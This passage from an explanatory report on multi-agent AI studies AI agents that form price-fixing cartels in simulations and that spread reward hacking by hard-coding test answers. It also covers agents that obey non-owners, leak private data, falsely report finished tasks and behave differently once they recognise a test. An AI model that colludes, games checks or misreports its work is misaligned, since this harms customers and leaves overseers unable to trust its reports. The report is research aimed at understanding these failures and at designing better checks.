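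Five games is a very small sample, so Andon Labs ran 24 more in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally likely to form cartels, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

The models' statements about price-fixing did not reliably predict what they would do. In one run, Fable 5 called it "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later considered proposing it as "market stabilization". Opus 4.8 once declined to collude because doing so was "probably against the rules". In another case, it noted that the rules didn't forbid coordination, agreed to it, and raised its main drinks prices by about 34%.

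The setup makes such conduct more likely. The standard prompt tells agents that they will be "judged solely" on their final bank balance. In the July games, an email to management brought only an automatic reply that the report "may or may not be acted upon", and nobody intervened. An instruction not to fix prices might have changed the agents' behaviour considerably. TechRepublic mentions a separate benchmark in which a clear instruction against coercion reduced the worst behaviour of every model tested.

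The agents also often knew that their customers weren't real, and Fable 5 gave this as a reason to skip a payment. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Fable 5.2, playing alone, recognised the benchmark and recalled details from its paper. The model suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and placed only small orders. An agent that knows it is in a simulation may behave worse because nobody gets hurt, or better because somebody is watching, so the arena can't show how often agents would form cartels in a real market.

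### How cheating spreads

A bad habit can pass from one agent to another without any agreement, whereas a cartel requires two agents that want the same thing. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this for reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. The 17 experiments, each with its design and analysis fixed in advance, involved about 20,000 agents, counting an agent again in every round it played.

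Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which had the wrong expected answer. For example, if the right answer for an input was 7 but the test required 8, correct code would fail. Agents were instructed not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Adding a line that returned 8 only for that input, for example, counted as cheating.

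Agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put them in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of the code teammates submitted in the previous round. Code that passed the visible tests was labelled "accepted". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect varied between models. The table shows the percentage that cheated when Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats the record contained.

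| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. But Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so this result does not show that Claude models in general resist bad examples.

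Luna's cheating rate was 44% in teams with no cheat in view, compared with 7% alone. Most of the difference comes from a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When single agents read this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. Team size hardly mattered. With an empty record, none of 155 agents cheated in teams of 7, and 2 of 159 cheated in teams of 256.

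Agents may copy a cheat because its acceptance looks like permission, or because it shows them code that works. Vaid's results support both explanations. Agents copied the same cheat much more often when it was labelled "accepted" in the record. Adding a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, which is still high for a method recorded as having led to a penalty. Even a rejected cheat can influence other agents if they can still read it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one cheated anyway.

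The habit of cheating lasted, but mainly within one conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. So the notes carried over little of the effect, whereas in the drift experiments, stored strategies made an agent much less safe.

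Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread from a single agent. Each agent could read the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On one problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Exposure to a cheating neighbour was not random after the first round, so this comparison is weaker evidence of cause than the experiments that assigned agents to different records. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

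A simple model shows how one problem can spread through a group of agents while another dies out. If six agents see each act of cheating and each copies it with probability $c$, one cheater at first produces $6c$ new ones on average. With $c = 0.1$, that is 0.6, and the cheating dies out unless something keeps restarting it. With $c = 0.3$, it is 1.8, and the cheating grows. A modest difference in how likely each agent is to copy cheating, which a small test could easily miss, can therefore determine whether cheating spreads through the whole network.

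Honest agents could reduce the spread of cheating if they spoke up early. In teams with one cheater whose code had no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning in the team chat, and 2 after two. Once the cheat had been accepted into the shared record, 82% cheated despite a warning. An honest agent's note in the shared record, rather than the chat, made almost no difference. In the networks, warnings reduced cheating from 30% to 12%.

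Vaid's experiments show that a model's score when tested alone can be a very poor predictor of how the same model behaves in a team. They don't measure how often cheating would start or spread in ordinary work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, used Luna for the first 14, and gave agents only programming problems with one faulty test.

### Agents with shared channels

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) looked at agents in a less controlled setting. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with agents that had lasting memory, email accounts, a shared chat service and the ability to run commands on a computer. Some researchers behaved like ordinary users and others tried to cause trouble. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, gave away private information, damaged systems they were supposed to look after and used up computing resources without limit. Unsafe practices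 passed from one agent to another. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. False reports are particularly harmful in a group because the next agent may plan based on them.

The study describes individual cases, so it can't establish how common such failures are. Many of the failures required only one agent and one person, but the shared channels made it harder to contain a failure and to work out who was responsible for it.

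### Groups that do reliable work

Large groups of agents have also completed very demanding projects. Axiom Math (2026) reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of agents produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages, and the work exposed mostly minor errors in it. Anthropic reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) that dozens of agents took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

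These agents also built on each other's work, so sharing a record does not by itself make a group unreliable. One difference is that a program verifies every step of a formal proof, so an agent that copies a false argument from a teammate gets an error. In Vaid's experiments, the check was wrong and accepted exactly the work that broke the rules. A proof checker has one similar limitation, because it can't verify that a formal statement means what the mathematicians intended. People still have to read the definitions and the main statement, which are far shorter than the proof.

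The agents also had a common goal, and none gained when another failed. Axiom Math's staff directed its agents, and a single researcher directed Anthropic's. In the arena, each agent gained from a rival's losses, nobody enforced the truces, and an agent could judge a promise only by waiting to see whether the other agent kept it.

Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes. A team with a common goal can still go wrong if its check is faulty, as Vaid's teams did. The check probably matters most for predicting the result. If it is sound, an observer can be confident that any proof the group finally submits is valid, however the agents reach it. Most decisions in running a shop have no such check. For code, Vaid suggests a similar check, accepting a submission only after it passes hidden tests. An agent can't tailor its code to a test input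 it has never seen, although hidden tests can be wrong too.
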